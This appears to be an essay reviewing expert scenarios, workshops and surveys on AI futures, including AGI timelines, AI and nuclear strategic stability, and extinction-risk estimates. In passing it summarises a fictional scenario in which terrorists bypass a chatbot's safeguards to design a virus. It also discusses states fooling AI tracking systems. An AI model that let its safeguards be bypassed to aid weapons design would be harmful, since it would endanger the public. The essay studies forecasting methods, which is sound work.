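- ***If Humans Were Free – The Self-Actualization Economy.*** Governments prepare early, work out how to phase in a basic income and encourage self-employment. Most people no longer depend on a job for their income or their sense of worth.

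*Mixed Bag* shows how a survey answer changes when it becomes part of a story. Its 2050 workforce of 6 billion consists of 2 billion employees, 2 billion self-employed people, 1 billion people in the informal economy and 1 billion who are unemployed or between occupations. Unemployment is therefore up to 17 per cent, which is fairly close to the panel's 16 per cent for 2030, well below its 24 per cent for 2050 and nearly three times the 2015 rate. Yet the narrator, looking back, calls the early fears of mass unemployment "unfounded", so readers who remember the tone will be reassured despite the increase.

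The scenarios also leave out the view of several panellists that people were exaggerating the pace of change. These panellists expected AI that learns for itself only around 2050 or later. One wrote that its arrival sooner "would change everything". AGI arrives in all three scenarios, in *Mixed Bag* in the 2030s. The scenarios therefore don't show the panel's disagreement about whether AGI would come in time to matter, although that question affects the future of work at least as much as basic income does.

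The writers' own views may have filled some of the gaps. Jerome Glenn, who leads the project, told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that ideally the world would have begun its transition to "the self-actualization economy" by 2040. The most hopeful of the three scenarios has the same name. Glenn may have taken the idea from the panel, or a writer who already had it may have turned the panel's answers into the scenario. The organisers could have made this clear by listing each scenario's main assumptions beside the answers and comments that supported or contradicted them.

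### What the workshops produced

Glenn wrote scenarios for countries to use in developing their own long-term strategies, as he explained in The Millennium Project's *Global Scenarios and National Workshops to Address Future Work/Technology Dynamics* (2015). According to the project's *STEM Education Is Not Enough to Address the Future of Work*, the workshops produced hundreds of suggestions, which the project condensed into 93 actions. The final report gives each action a page with a summary of the experts' judgments.

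The 2019 draft lists the five actions that the panels rated most effective in each of five fields. Some examples are:

| Field | Action |
|---|---|
| Government | Set up an independent national agency to forecast and assess technology |
| Education | Teach students about possible futures, as schools teach history |
| Business and labour | Agree on a new social contract for workers' rights |
| Culture and media | Turn libraries, old post offices and cinemas into places for learning and the arts |
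| Science and technology | Set national standards for the security of connected devices |

At least five of the 25 actions call for more forecasting or for teaching it. This is unsurprising, because many of the raters were futurists, and people tend to think their own work is effective. None of the 25 mentions a basic income, though most of the original panel had favoured one and it has an important role in two of the scenarios. The raters may have been different people from the original panel. The 25 are the actions rated most effective, not most feasible, and some are very ambitious, such as a global system for sharing resources, including labour, by 2050.

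It is hard to tell how much the three scenarios contributed to this list, since a workshop on the future of work would probably have suggested lifelong learning without them. The project could have given half the workshops the scenarios and the other half only the survey results, then had raters compare the suggestions without knowing which group they came from. If the scenarios work as intended, the workshops that read them should have suggested more actions aimed beyond the next few years.

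### Five scenarios for AGI in 2035

In the project's study of work, people read the scenarios before they proposed actions. The project reversed this order for its AGI study, in which participants rated possible rules and models of governance in 2023 and the scenarios came afterwards. The Millennium Project (2024) announced the first drafts that July. The finished scenarios appeared in an August 2026 report, together with the results of the earlier phases.

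Five people wrote them: Glenn; Ben Goertzel; Mariana Todorova, who represents Bulgaria on AI at UNESCO; and the futurists David Wood and José Cordeiro. Di Berardo (2026), in *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference*, summarises what becomes of governance in each story:

| Scenario | Governance of AGI |
|---|---|
| *Humanity Gets Lucky* | Countries cooperate before problems force them to |
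| *ASI Awakens* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) | Decentralised |
| *Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister* | Institutions evolve and take in new rights, presumably for AI |
| *UN AGI Governance* | The UN leads a system with several levels |
| *Too Little, Too Late* | Institutions fail |

The project had planned for its earlier phases to provide "context and some content" for the five scenarios. Two scenarios clearly correspond to models that participants rated. *UN AGI Governance* resembles the proposed UN agency, and *ASI Awakens* resembles the decentralised model. The other three are less closely linked to the rated models. No scenario is named after the TransInstitution, the participants' favourite model, and none obviously matches the chip treaty.

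Because the ratings came first, the scenarios could not prompt any of the proposals. They could still show how the proposals might fail, if someone worked out what would happen to popular rules, such as the off switch, in *Too Little, Too Late*.

### Stories without probabilities

None of the project's scenarios comes with a probability, so a reader can't tell which futures are likely. The number of scenarios with a given outcome depends on what the writers wanted to cover, but readers may take it as a sign of how likely that outcome is. Three of the five AGI scenarios describe some kind of working governance, so a reader could easily conclude that the odds of it are better than even. When asked directly, the European panel in the policy Delphi rated strong global governance by 2030 as highly desirable but gave it only a middling probability.

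Detail can also mislead readers. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, though the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

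AI scenarios are full of details that make them more convincing but less probable. In February 2024, before the project announced its drafts, *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope* (Wood, 2024) included a story called "Too little too late", which may be an early version of the scenario with the same title. It starts with a real event, the WannaCry computer attack of 2017. Fake videos then swing elections, and in 2027 terrorists bypass a chatbot's safeguards and use it to design a virus meant to kill only people who have recently worn a smartwatch. Nearly a billion people die before scientists find an antidote, and a second virus kills everyone else. The story's general claim, that people will ignore several warnings before a catastrophe, is far more likely than this specific version of it, and is the part that a government could act on.

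An organiser could get probabilities for scenarios by asking a panel about the events that distinguish them. Suppose the panel gives a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2035, and a 20 per cent chance that, if AGI does arrive by then, a binding treaty will already be in force. That makes three kinds of future: AGI under a treaty (8 per cent), AGI without one (32 per cent) and no AGI by 2035 (60 per cent). Writers could then produce a scenario for each. The project's five scenarios are all about the transition to AGI, so with these invented numbers they would leave out the most likely kind of future.

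### Are scenarios meant to predict?

Futurists reply that this criticism mistakes the purpose of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* recommends that policymakers use them to "stress-test policies against a range of futures" and find the policies that hold up. The think tank's five scenarios run from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. Daheim and Wintermann likewise say they aim to find options for action, not to make exact forecasts. Wood hopes all but one of the four stories in the collection will be "self-blocking prophecies", which prompt readers to stop them from coming true.

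The reply is a good one when people do test policies this way. Free online education for adults, which the panels also rated highly, would be useful in all three of the project's worlds of 2050, so a government doesn't need to know which is coming. Another highly rated action, a programme to prevent conflict between people with and without technological enhancements, matters only if many people get enhancements. But the panels rated each action's effectiveness and feasibility in general, not in each scenario, so their ratings don't show which actions would work in every future. The range of futures also matters. The Centre's set includes one in which AI progress stalls, and the Millennium Project's doesn't, so only the Centre's can be used to check whether an expensive policy would be wasted in that case.

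Organisers also weaken the reply when they make predictions themselves. The announcement in which Glenn explained the purpose of the scenarios opens with a conditional forecast that the world will face "massive unemployment by 2050" unless the nature of work changes, and presents this as a key conclusion of the study.

Some writers intend their scenarios as forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how a race to build superhuman AI might go, and stated that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They drew on trends, war games and expert comments, wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded it and started over. People can check such a scenario against events, which is an advantage over scenarios not meant as predictions. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that the year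 in the title was their single most likely date for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Qubit, a Hungarian science site, reports in *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026) that the same team presents its July 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040*, as a strategic scenario about how to avoid catastrophe, not as a prophecy.

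## Expert workshops on AI and nuclear stability

Exercises can also start from scenarios. In 2017 RAND gave a group of specialists four sketches of future conflicts between nuclear powers and asked how AI might be used in each. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Federation of American Scientists have since held workshops on the same subject. All three organisations published arguments and lists of dangers, but no votes or probabilities.

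### What strategic stability means

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or to fear that it will have to. It depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. States protect this ability by putting missiles on submarines or on launchers that move by road or rail. A state that trusts its weapons to stay hidden can take time during a crisis to check whether an alarm is real. If it thinks a rival could find and destroy them, it may want to use them before it loses them.

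Geist and Lohn (2018) explain in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, RAND's report on its workshops, that the goals of nuclear strategy conflict. A threat of automatic, overwhelming retaliation is the best way to deter a surprise attack. But in a crisis, when states move their forces to signal to each other, the same threat could turn a misunderstanding into a war.

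### How a workshop collects judgments

The hosts invite specialists, often from fields with little contact, and give them questions or scenarios. The participants discuss these all together or in small groups, and the hosts write a report. RAND followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

This rule hides speakers' identities from readers, but not from the colleagues, clients or rivals in the room. A workshop lacks the anonymity of a Delphi study, and participants don't have to commit to an answer before the discussion starts. It also has no fixed rule for combining opinions, so the hosts decide what the group thought. It is therefore only partly a structured elicitation.

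### RAND's three workshops

| Workshop, 2017 | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica, 1 May | 16, many of them RAND researchers | Work out the details of four conflicts and find uses for AI in them |
| San Francisco, 25 May | 19: 7 in AI, 5 in national security, 3 in both, 4 in neither | Discuss whether AI could track missile launchers, whether it should advise leaders, and what nuclear arms control can teach |
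| Arlington, 9 June | 15: 8 focused on nuclear issues, 5 on AI (mostly AI policy), 2 others | Suggest how policymakers should respond |

In the four conflicts, Russia gains a large lead in long-range nuclear weapons, China catches up with the United States and Russia, Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to drive out an Indian invasion, and a collapsing North Korea attacks its neighbours. The hosts started from these conflicts because they thought relations between states were easier to predict than AI.

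The participants were familiar with four paths for AI up to 2040. It could stall, improve steadily, make a sudden jump but remain worse than people at some things, or become superintelligent. Geist and Lohn concentrated on the second and third paths. They considered these almost the same for nuclear security because in both AI would do more and more tasks better than people but still make mistakes. They thought a stall would probably change little, and a superintelligence would save or destroy humanity whatever happened to nuclear weapons.

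They then sorted opinions about nuclear security into three camps:

| Camp | Main belief | What it implies for missile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Nuclear war is too complex, and the data too poor, for AI to change much | AI will not reliably tell real launchers from decoys, even by 2040 |
| Alarmists | AI could upset the nuclear balance, and leaders should not trust it with nuclear decisions | A tracker that only seems to work could push a rival to strike first or build more weapons |
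| Subversionists | Opponents can trick AI systems | A state that can fool the tracker can trust its launchers again |

The report does not give the number of people in each camp. Geist and Lohn warn that the workshops may have underrepresented the Complacents, because the participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields.

### Could AI find mobile missile launchers?

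The San Francisco workshop split over whether AI could let a state track and target its rival's launchers. A subgroup made up mostly of nuclear-security specialists concluded that it could. Another subgroup argued that states would be able to hide their launchers, because an opponent can trick most machine-learning systems. This subgroup included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce convincing fakes while another learns to detect them. The Arlington participants discussed the question without reaching a consensus, possibly because most of them did not know the technique. They suggested attacking the tracker's sensors and communications instead.

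The nuclear specialists may have overrated a technology from outside their field, or the AI expert may have persuaded the rest of the subgroup. If the participants had written down private estimates before the discussion, the hosts could have compared these explanations.

Geist and Lohn also used a RAND model that did not come from the workshops. In this model, an attacker who knows a launcher's exact position must still allow for its movement while the missile is in flight. With a flight time of ten minutes, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to cover a single launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if the attacker fired them from close by. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest that rivals could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance from each other's launchers.

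A system for tracking launchers can be too unreliable to justify an attack and still frighten the state that owns them. Suppose a state has 40 launchers, and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The rival's chance of destroying all 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, about 1.5 per cent, and on average four would survive to retaliate, so an attack would be reckless. But the state would expect to lose 36 launchers, and might doubt that the remaining four would deter its rival. In a crisis it could decide to launch at the first warning. For this reason, Geist and Lohn think AI may be most dangerous when it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty".

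The belief that AI is easy to trick could lower nuclear risk for some uses of AI and raise it for others. A state that is confident it can fool its rival's AI tracker has less reason to launch early. A state that is confident it can fool the AI in its rival's early-warning system may think it can attack without being noticed in time, so the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it. A single rating for "the effect of AI on nuclear risk" would have hidden this difference.

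### SIPRI's regional series

SIPRI held four workshops in 2018 and 2019. The first, in Stockholm, dealt with Europe and North America. According to SIPRI, more than 35 people from 14 countries attended, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Workshops on East Asia in Beijing and on South Asia in Colombo followed. The last workshop was in New York. The EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* reports that more than 25 participants from 11 countries worked through scenarios and discussed ways for rivals to build confidence in each other.

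SIPRI published a book of essays for each region. The Euro-Atlantic volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), has 14 contributors, the East Asian one 13 and the South Asian one eight. The contributors are named, so readers can see who holds which opinion, which they can't in RAND's report. But fewer than half of the Stockholm participants can have written for the book on their region, and an official who speaks freely in private may not want to publish an essay.

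SIPRI's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), starts from the hypothesis that AI's effects will differ by region. It lists the factors that could matter, including arsenal size, geography, and how evenly matched rivals are in technology.

Some scholars fear that swarms of cheap underwater drones will be able to find missile submarines in the open ocean, but naval specialists are reportedly very sceptical, because water distorts the signals that sensors need. Drones could more easily watch the narrow passages that submarines use to reach their patrol areas. This is a bigger problem for China, France, India and the UK, which have few missile submarines, than for Russia and the United States. Chinese experts showed a marked interest in this problem.

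The effect also depends on which rival adopts AI. If the stronger state uses it to improve its nuclear forces, the weaker one may lose confidence in its deterrent, whereas adoption by the weaker state may restore the balance. With more than two rivals, one system can have both effects. For instance, India might build an AI system to keep up with China that also widens its lead over Pakistan.

The regions also differed in how far the debate had developed. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, an announcement of the South Asian volume, describes the subject as underexplored by scholars inside and outside the region. Lora Saalman told the EastWest Institute in *Dr. Lora Saalman Joins SIPRI Workshop on Impact of Technologies* (2018) that a great deal of work remained even in Europe and North America, where one might expect the most agreement.

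Boulanin and colleagues identify four uses of AI that could upset nuclear deterrence: finding hidden weapons, improving non-nuclear strikes on nuclear forces, strengthening missile defence, and delivering nuclear weapons autonomously. They also find it hard to imagine that AI alone would trigger a nuclear war, since political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. Boulanin told SIPRI that answers about when and how states will adopt AI for nuclear purposes "can only be speculative", because the states have not been open about their plans.

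### A roundtable in 2026

On 10 February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was its partner and funded the event. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants sorted the uses of AI into eight groups, which were research, monitoring (including early warning), advice to leaders, war planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces, and directing forces, up to launching weapons.

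Participants agreed that the risk varies greatly between these uses. They saw research as one of the safer ones and thought advice to leaders could be extremely risky. One panellist argued that slowness can prevent escalation by leaving time for diplomats to talk, whereas the US military wants to adopt AI quickly and speed up its work.

In 2017, RAND's participants debated whether leaders would ever let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war. Some were convinced they would not, while others, apparently the younger ones, could easily imagine it. By 2026, some American nuclear command and communications systems already used AI, and the roundtable discussed which uses to allow and how to test them. Participants warned that a model can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so a general certification would mean little. They recommended testing the people and the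 AI together.

The roundtable reached no single conclusion on whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. The Federation's report recommends specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. An organiser could base a Delphi survey on the eight groups by describing one system from each and asking experts for the probability that it causes a false alarm or an unintended launch within ten years.

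Concern about second-strike weapons has continued. Sethi's (2026) policy brief discusses fears for their survival first among four ways that AI could harm stability. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) comes from a project that again included workshops. At the time, governments were discussing human control of nuclear weapons but had not agreed on what it means.

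### What a reader can infer without votes

A workshop report can show that informed people raised a danger and set out their reasoning, which readers can then check. It is much weaker evidence of how many participants agreed. Geist and Lohn write that "most participants" in Arlington doubted that arms control for AI was feasible or desirable. With 15 people in the room, that could mean anything from eight to 14, or 53 to 93 per cent. They also write that participants "seemed to agree", but some may simply have kept quiet.

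The participants' opinions are also hard to separate from the hosts'. Boulanin and colleagues drew their four dangerous uses from both published work and the workshops, so a reader can't tell which ones the participants would have named unprompted. The Federation, by contrast, presents its policy options as its own and states that participants do not necessarily endorse them.

SIPRI's report and Geist and Lohn both conclude that a feared capability can cause trouble before it works, but their agreement is only modest support because the report cites Geist and Lohn. Participants in 2017 and 2026 also doubted that governments could copy the institutions that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. That agreement is slightly stronger evidence because AI changed so much between those years, though both groups came largely from the American policy world.

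A few private questions would have made the reports much easier to interpret. RAND could have asked everyone to estimate the chance that by 2040 some state will be able to locate nine-tenths of a rival's mobile launchers at once, and the chance that the rival will believe the state can do so. Participants could have answered anonymously before and after the discussion, and RAND could have published the spread of answers and any changes. The gap between the two probabilities would have shown how much of the danger comes from fear of the technology. Some officials might refuse to answer, however, because an honest estimate would reveal secret facts they know about tracking.

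### Why hold workshops at all

Secrecy is also the best reason to use the format. RAND's Arlington workshop included people from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department, who might not have criticised American nuclear plans under their own names. They noted that the modernisation programme had many vulnerabilities but saw no obviously better alternative.

Workshops can also bring together experts from rival countries. A Russian or Chinese specialist can explain which American system worries them, and an American can ask why. An online Delphi could carry the same exchange, but more slowly and without the participants getting to know each other. Workshops can provide this benefit without publishing a probability. The exchange doesn't show that the participants' governments have learned anything, since those who attended were a mixture of officials and independent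 experts.

Discussion is also good for finding dangers the hosts did not think of, because participants can change the question. In San Francisco, the question was whether AI could find launchers, and the subgroup with the AI expert changed it to whether the launchers' owners could fool the AI.

Minority views can be valuable too. Several AI researchers in San Francisco argued that hardware might become the limiting factor in AI, and that governments might be able to control it because so few factories made the necessary chips. Many other participants were sceptical. By 2026, according to the Federation, AI diplomacy often concerned controls on such hardware. Export controls fall far short of an arms control treaty, but the researchers had identified a point where governments could intervene. A Delphi that dropped the lowest-rated items might have eliminated their idea in the first round.

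## What structured elicitation adds to one-shot surveys

The nuclear workshops gathered arguments without counting how many people accepted them, whereas large one-shot surveys collect thousands of opinions but few reasons. AI Impacts has run the best-known series of such surveys on AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. They show how much careful organisers can achieve without feedback, discussion or a hand-picked panel, and where one of those might have helped.

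### What a large survey does well

For the fourth survey, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10 per cent. After the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The third survey had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15 per cent. The early conference surveys had at most a few hundred replies, mostly from people who had chosen to attend an event.

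A fixed invitation list matters as much as a survey's size. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked an audience at Harvard how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The third survey had asked AI researchers almost the same question. The median answer was 5 per cent among the AI researchers and between 40 and 60 per cent in the audience before the event started. The audience had chosen to come to an event on AI risk, which probably explains much of the gap, although the Harvard question also differed slightly and came more than two years later.

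AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes other precautions. The invitation to the third survey gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would not be especially likely to reply. The organisers paid respondents, sent reminders, and tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end of the survey.

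Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the third survey to effective altruism, whose critics think talk of distant catastrophes distracts people from present harms. If worried people had been over-represented, respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines should have given lower figures than the rest, but they gave the same median, 5 per cent. That is good evidence about the people who replied, but it can't show what the 85 per cent who didn't reply think. The organisers of the fourth survey also believe it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it draws on.

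Repeating the same survey questions shows how forecasts change over time. Respondents saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in the second, 2047 in the third and 2042 in the fourth. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, unlike in older predictions, which kept putting human-level AI about 25 years away. Part of the drop between 2022 and 2023 could be due to a change in respondents, because the organisers recruited from six venues instead of two.

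However, a headline figure can exaggerate a change. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power doubled between the third and fourth surveys, from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Respondents often give round numbers, so the median can jump from one to the next when a few people change their answers. When the organisers pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 per cent. If about 20 of those had given a lower figure, the pooled median would have been below 10 per cent.

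### One milestone with two dates

The surveys also ask about a second milestone, "full automation of labor". AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. The two targets sound almost the same, but the dates for an even chance are decades apart:

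| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for full automation in 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the third survey, and the rest from Portfolio.

The gap is also in the wrong direction. Respondents expect full automation to come later than high-level machine intelligence, but occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The organisers say they don't know why the gap is so large. One likely cause is that respondents to the occupation question first consider particular jobs, including one they expect to be among the last that machines can do. Thinking about a surgeon's job, for example, may make them slower to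 say that machines will soon do everything.

The organisers could detect this inconsistency because they assigned the two questions at random. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different respondents answered each one, so the gap comes from the questions and not from the people. A Delphi with only one wording would have missed the problem. But no respondent saw both dates, so nobody had to explain or correct them. In a second round, the organisers could have shown each person both questions and asked which answer they would keep.

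Analysts also make choices after the survey closes. They fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then combine thousands of these curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. If someone gives 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2060 and 90 per cent by 2200, a simple curve may not pass through all three points, so its 50 per cent date may not be 2060.

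The form of a question also affects answers about risk. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. The two results are compatible, because a person can see a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still worry more about something that is already happening. But a newspaper could report either one as what AI researchers think.

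### Does feedback make answers more accurate?

The best-known evidence for revising answers comes from ten experiments that Dalkey ran at RAND in 1968. In 14 groups of 11 to 30, university students gave about 13,000 answers to about 350 factual questions whose answers could be found in an almanac. Anonymous feedback improved the group's estimate more often than it worsened it, while face-to-face discussion did the reverse.

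He found that people moved further if their first answer was far from the group's median, and that the distance from the true answer also affected how far they moved. This suggests how a group's estimate can improve even when its members learn only what the others guessed. Suppose the true figure is 100 and five people guess 40, 50, 60, 90 and 100. The median is 60 and the mean is 68. The two lowest guessers know little about the subject, so they move halfway to the median, to 50 and 55. The two highest know more and move only slightly, to 88 and 97. Everyone who moved went towards 60, but the mean rises to 70 because the better-informed people moved less.

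Some students answering almanac questions half-remember the answer and probably know that they do. It is much less clear who is better informed about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Another of Dalkey's results may not carry over to AI forecasts either. His groups' first-round errors were larger when their answers were more spread out, so agreement was a sign of accuracy. But RAND's 1964 automation panel agreed unusually closely about when a machine would excel at IQ tests, and was wrong by decades.

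Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND report, judged the method much more harshly. He examined about 150 studies against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, and found vague questions, snap judgements on complicated subjects and no consistent way of deciding who was an expert. He thought agreement often came from "manipulated group suggestion", and that results from experts and laypeople were often indistinguishable. Because Delphi organisers rarely compared their panels' answers with outside evidence, he doubted the forecasts' accuracy. He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it.

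Sackman admitted that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he did not systematically compare Delphi with rival techniques. He preferred questionnaires designed by measurement specialists and tested under controlled conditions. The AI Impacts surveys, which are pretested and randomly vary question wording, come much closer to that than most Delphi studies on AI do.

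Later reviewers had more experiments to draw on but disagreed about what they showed. Fred Woudenberg concluded in 1991 that Delphi was no more accurate than other ways of combining judgements, and that pressure to conform produced much of its consensus. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright counted the results of controlled comparisons. Delphi groups beat a plain statistical combination of separate answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Many of the experiments, like Dalkey's, had students answer questions with known answers.

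Feedback probably helps a little when somebody in the group knows something the others don't. There is little evidence from AI exercises. The 272-expert risk study did not report how much its ratings changed. In SaferAI's cyber pilot, members of each group moved closer to agreement over the two rounds, but the two groups moved further apart.

The largest test was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. They forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. After months of debate, neither group had moved much towards the other. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at about 3 per cent.

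This lack of agreement is a problem for anyone who expects feedback to improve estimates, but it also counts against Sackman's complaint that the procedure mostly manufactures agreement. Perhaps neither side thought the other knew anything it didn't. Dalkey's students would also have kept their original estimates under that condition.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since been resolved. Participants had forecast how well AI would score by June 2025 on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and questions about long texts. The experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the scores that AI reached, and the superforecasters underestimated progress even more. Months of structured argument had not led either group to anticipate how quickly AI would improve.

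### Reasons on record

Written reasons can show why people disagree, even when nobody changes their mind. The 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey, for example, collected few of them. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked members of the Council and of a linked network of foreign-policy institutes about the world in 2035. They received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June.

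Respondents placed the future of advanced AI on a slider from 0, where two or three actors can build the leading systems, to 100, where dozens can. Forty-six per cent expected it to stay concentrated and 54 per cent expected it to spread. Only one in ten scored near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps may disagree about whether ever-larger models will keep improving, or may mean different things by the spread of AI. Engineers can study whether larger models will keep improving, though the camps may hardly disagree if they are only using the term differently.

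The Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, allowed 10 to 12 minutes for four sections. It invited respondents to give reasons for their ranking of four possible futures, but not for their slider scores. A Delphi organiser would have sent the two-peaked result back to respondents and asked each side to explain its answers.

A summary can also misrepresent what respondents were asked when there is no text to check it against. Brandt and Segal state in their article on the main findings that more than 70 per cent of respondents consider a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". Respondents were asked how much each of seven events would shift their estimates if it happened within three years, not which trigger was most likely. More than 70 per cent thought an accident would make governance more coherent, but they thought the same of a binding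 treaty.

The one-shot survey worked well on other points. More than 80 per cent of respondents expected poorly coordinated governance of AI, and only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions to keep pace with the technology. With majorities that large, a second round would probably not have changed the result. The results still depend on who answered. Eighty-four per cent of those who gave a location were in North America, 41 per cent of those who gave an age were 65 or older, and 17 per cent of those who gave a profession worked in AI or computer science research.

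### Tighter definitions and the current dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to avoid the vagueness of "human-level AI" in its repeated surveys of experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it defined AGI as a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast whether and when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

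The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, their median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Headlines tend to omit this condition. Multiplying these chances by 80 per cent gives a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. These results are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

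Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on a Romanian technology site, reports a quick poll that the publication Cybernews ran among 103 AI researchers in October 2026. It defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Twenty-two per cent said it already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five. The latest figures from these exercises look like this:

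| Who answered | When | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (fourth survey) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers (fourth survey) | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
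| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Researchers polled by Cybernews | October 2026 | Matches a well-trained person on many intellectual tasks | Three to five years away |

The dates don't follow the difficulty of the targets. The first target includes physical work, so it should take longer than the institute's, but its date is earlier, even though respondents answered 16 months sooner. Differences in who answered must explain some of this. Some of it may come from the definition, since a list of conditions reminds people how many ways an impressive system can fall short. A tighter definition makes it possible to judge a forecast later, which is a good reason to use one, but it doesn't necessarily make the forecast better.

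### A panel that answers again and again

The institute's definition comes from a project that falls between a one-shot survey and a Delphi, surveying the same people roughly once a month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, lists highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists among the members. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Members spent a median of 44 minutes on a survey and gave written reasons. But unlike participants in a Delphi, they do not respond to each other's arguments before settling on a final figure.

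This design recruits the company staff whom the AI Impacts sample tends to miss. It also separates changes in people's views from changes in who answers. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked where AI would rank by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance. Electricity, a technology of the century, is at level 8, and agriculture, a technology of the millennium, is at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over those nine months of rapid progress in AI, three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 per cent moved up by more than that and 11 per cent moved down by more.

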